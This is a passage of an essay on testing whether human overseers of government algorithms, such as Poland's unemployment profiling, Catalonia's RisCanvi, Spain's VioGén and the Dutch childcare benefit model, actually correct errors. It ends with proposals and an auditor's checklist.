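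The clerks' acceptance didn't mean they thought the results were right. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local offices said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. The override count also missed some disagreement. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that some clerks treated the computer's result as final, some treated it as one part of their assessment, and others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk could adjust the profile by changing the questionnaire answers, and the software would then have recorded the result as accepted.

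Comparing groups would probably have been the most revealing test. Poland's Supreme Audit Office eventually found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third group, which got little help from local offices. Inserting known errors would have been harder. Officials had tuned the formula to put set proportions of people into each group, so nobody could say which profile was right for a particular person, or therefore when a clerk should have overridden it. Designing the test would have exposed this problem before the system went into use.

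The labour ministry said in 2018 that it planned to change the tool. Later that year the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should not have decided by regulation which data the tool used, and the government decided to abolish the tool by December 2019. *How Context Matters*, a later study of Polish caseworkers, concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how well they could oversee it. This is a reason to test overseers in their own offices, since a laboratory test would leave out most of these factors.

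### Spain's risk scores

About 100 "validators" review the risk ratings that RisCanvi gives to prisoners in Catalonia. Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department said the result guides decisions but does not determine them. He also said the validators' rating matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. No outsider audited the tool in its first eleven years.

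Two audits followed. The auditing company Eticas, working from public data and interviews, found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability and said many staff neither trusted it nor had training in how it worked. Desmarais (2024) reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* that Eticas's chief executive, Gemma Galdon Clavell, said nobody was measuring how people handled the algorithm's suggestions. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the tool's development, replied that it reduced mistakes in releasing prisoners and had changed substantially since 2015, the year of the data Eticas used. The justice department did not answer Desmarais's questions before publication.

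The department's own auditor had much better data. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) found that the tool's overall accuracy was comparable to similar tools abroad, and found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full assessment. But the full assessment had given a low or medium risk rating to 72% of the released prisoners who went on to commit a violent offence. Dribia explains that officials had chosen thresholds that reduced the number of people wrongly rated high-risk but missed more of those who reoffended.

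This analysis covered the algorithm's results but not the procedures around them, so it didn't show whether the validators made the ratings better or worse. Dribia's data included 104,604 full assessments. If validators changed the ratings in up to 5% of them, the department could compare the algorithm's rating, the validator's rating and what the prisoner did next in as many as 5,200 cases. It could do this without inserting anything, provided it had stored both ratings. The comparison would have gaps because prisoners who weren't released had no chance to reoffend outside prison.

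Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts, but more lenient. If so, validators who changed more ratings might make the decisions worse and keep more people in prison. This is another reason not to treat a high rate of agreement with the tool as proof that oversight has failed.

In February 2025 the Catalan newspaper Ara reported on a study which found that 5,785 of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents had no valid RisCanvi assessment. The department replied that an external audit had found the tool's predictive capacity "robust". But neither an accurate tool nor a good validator can help with a prisoner whom nobody has assessed. Any test of oversight should therefore begin by counting the cases that never reach an overseer.

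Spanish police use a different system, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a woman's abuser will attack her again. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, cites a 2022 audit that found officers had changed only about 5% of VioGén's scores. Officers could raise a score but not lower it, and had to justify the change in writing. Officials defend the system by saying that humans supervise it, since officers can change the scores. Martínez Cristóbal concludes that officers have little discretion and that human oversight does not work in practice.

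The workload and the extra report make this plausible, but the 5% doesn't prove it. If VioGén had set 5% of scores too low and officers had raised exactly those, their oversight would have been perfect. To test the oversight, the police could take old cases in which a woman was attacked after a low score, remove the outcome, and mix them with similar cases in which nothing happened. Officers who didn't know the cases would then decide whether to raise each score. If they raised scores no more often for the women who were later attacked than for the others, their power to change scores would not be helping to protect women at risk.

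### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a model to select childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and officials received no information about why the model had chosen a case. The administration stopped payments to many families and demanded that some repay tens of thousands of euros.

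The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and offered at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. That December, the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism in the tax administration.

A comparison by nationality could have exposed the selection years earlier. Inserting harmless applications with high scores would have shown whether officials could recognise them without knowing the reason for the score. Having a second official decide the same case might have revealed less, because the rule itself was harsh. Officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small missing payment, and the highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019. A second official applying the same rule would have reached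 the same result. Someone else has to judge whether the rules are fair, because tests of oversight measure whether people apply them correctly.

### Proving the oversight before adoption

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies still make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because officials can point to the person overseeing them. Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

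Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both and could reject the proposal. For the benefits office, this would mean testing caseworkers on several hundred closed claims before the model affected anyone.

The office should compare the new arrangement with the old one, which may also be untested, rather than with perfection. If caseworkers deciding alone wrongly refuse 60 people a month, and the model with a tested check would wrongly refuse 50, delay also harms people. A trial before adoption may make caseworkers look better at catching errors than they will be later, because they know someone is watching and haven't yet spent a year approving refusals that were nearly all correct.

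In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux also accepts that overseers are unreliable, but proposes designing oversight to survive the failure of individual overseers, on principles similar to those democracies apply to officials. Because democracies don't assume that officials are competent and honest, they limit terms of office, make officials give reasons, have groups take important decisions, and let courts review the result. The benefits office might similarly rotate its reviewers, have two people decide difficult claims, and publish its test results.

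More distrust of the model doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Suppose two caseworkers each independently catch half of the wrong refusals and overturn 5% of the correct ones. If either can override the model, 25 wrong refusals remain instead of the 50 that one caseworker would leave, but about 88 people who don't qualify get paid, so total errors rise from 95 to 113. If both have to agree, total errors fall to about 77, but 75 people wrongly go without their money. If the two tend to miss the same errors, the second adds little under either rule.

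Green's and Laux's proposals are compatible, and an office needs something from each. A trial before adoption can stop a system that nobody can oversee, a problem that rotating the reviewers would not fix. Later tests can catch a decline in oversight that nobody could have predicted from the trial. The proposals differ most when an office fails the trial. Green's would bar it from using the model, while someone who relied on Laux's principles alone might add another layer of review and go ahead. Green's answer is better for decisions that can take away someone's income, unless the office first shows that the added layer works.

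### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. They trace the phrase to control engineering, where the loop consists of sensors sending information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A benefit decision has no such loop. The claimant's data go in and a letter comes out, so the phrase doesn't describe what the caseworker does.

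The phrase "in the loop" has two everyday meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting them to act, whereas a person in a control loop is there to act. A manager can mean the first while the public understands the second. The law can encourage this, since involving a person may exempt a decision from some of the rules on automated decisions.

They advise asking whether the person helps to train the system or to make decisions with it, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether any work supports the claim. If the person has no evident effect, they would treat the claim as probable humanwashing. This presumption is sensible only if someone has looked for an effect. A person overseeing a nearly faultless model may go months without changing anything, so testing whether they could correct an error would require inserting some.

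### Whether logs can prove oversight

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can be complete and protected against tampering and still not show that a person was in charge. Organisations often offer their logs as proof of this, but a basic log records only that an action happened, when it happened, and whether the system permitted it. Whether a person could have intervened depends on whether they had the authority at that moment and enough time to use it.

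Suppose the benefits office's log reads "refusal approved, 14:02, user 17". An auditor can't tell whether user 17 had permission to override. If the office sent the day's letters at 14:00, the approval came too late to matter, but the auditor couldn't see this from the log unless it was linked to the record of letters. In Janssen's terms, a record needs labels for the legal meaning of each event, as well as the relations between events. The office could meet both conditions by recording, for each refusal, when the file reached the caseworker, what the caseworker was allowed to do, which documents they opened, and when the decision took effect.

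Janssen says these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a well-structared log can still be incomplete or false. The conditions also cover only questions about particular events, so meeting them can't show whether outcomes were fair across groups. The argument is logically convincing, but nobody yet knows how much the extra detail would help in practice. Janssen has designed an experiment in which panels of experts would try to answer questions about particular events from three kinds of record, but has not yet reported results.

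Even a perfect log would show only that the caseworker had the opportunity to correct a refusal. The office still needs the inserted errors and the second decisions to learn whether the caseworker would have recognised a wrong refusal.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor will usually receive an organisation chart and a list of training courses. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, who runs a compliance firm, notes that these are easy to observe but say little about whether anyone can really overturn an output. An auditor of the benefits office should ask for:

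- the number of decisions that took effect without reaching an overseer;
- the results of inserting known errors, including how many there were, who chose them and how closely they resembled the model's real mistakes;
- a random sample of decisions that a second person made again without seeing the first result, with the reasons for each disagreement;
- the time spent on each file, especially the shortest times, and the documents opened;
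- error rates after review for different groups of claimants;
- a few overrides, chosen by the auditor, with proof that the claimants received their money;
- the timings from the last unannounced rehearsal of a stop;
- what the office changed after its worst test result.
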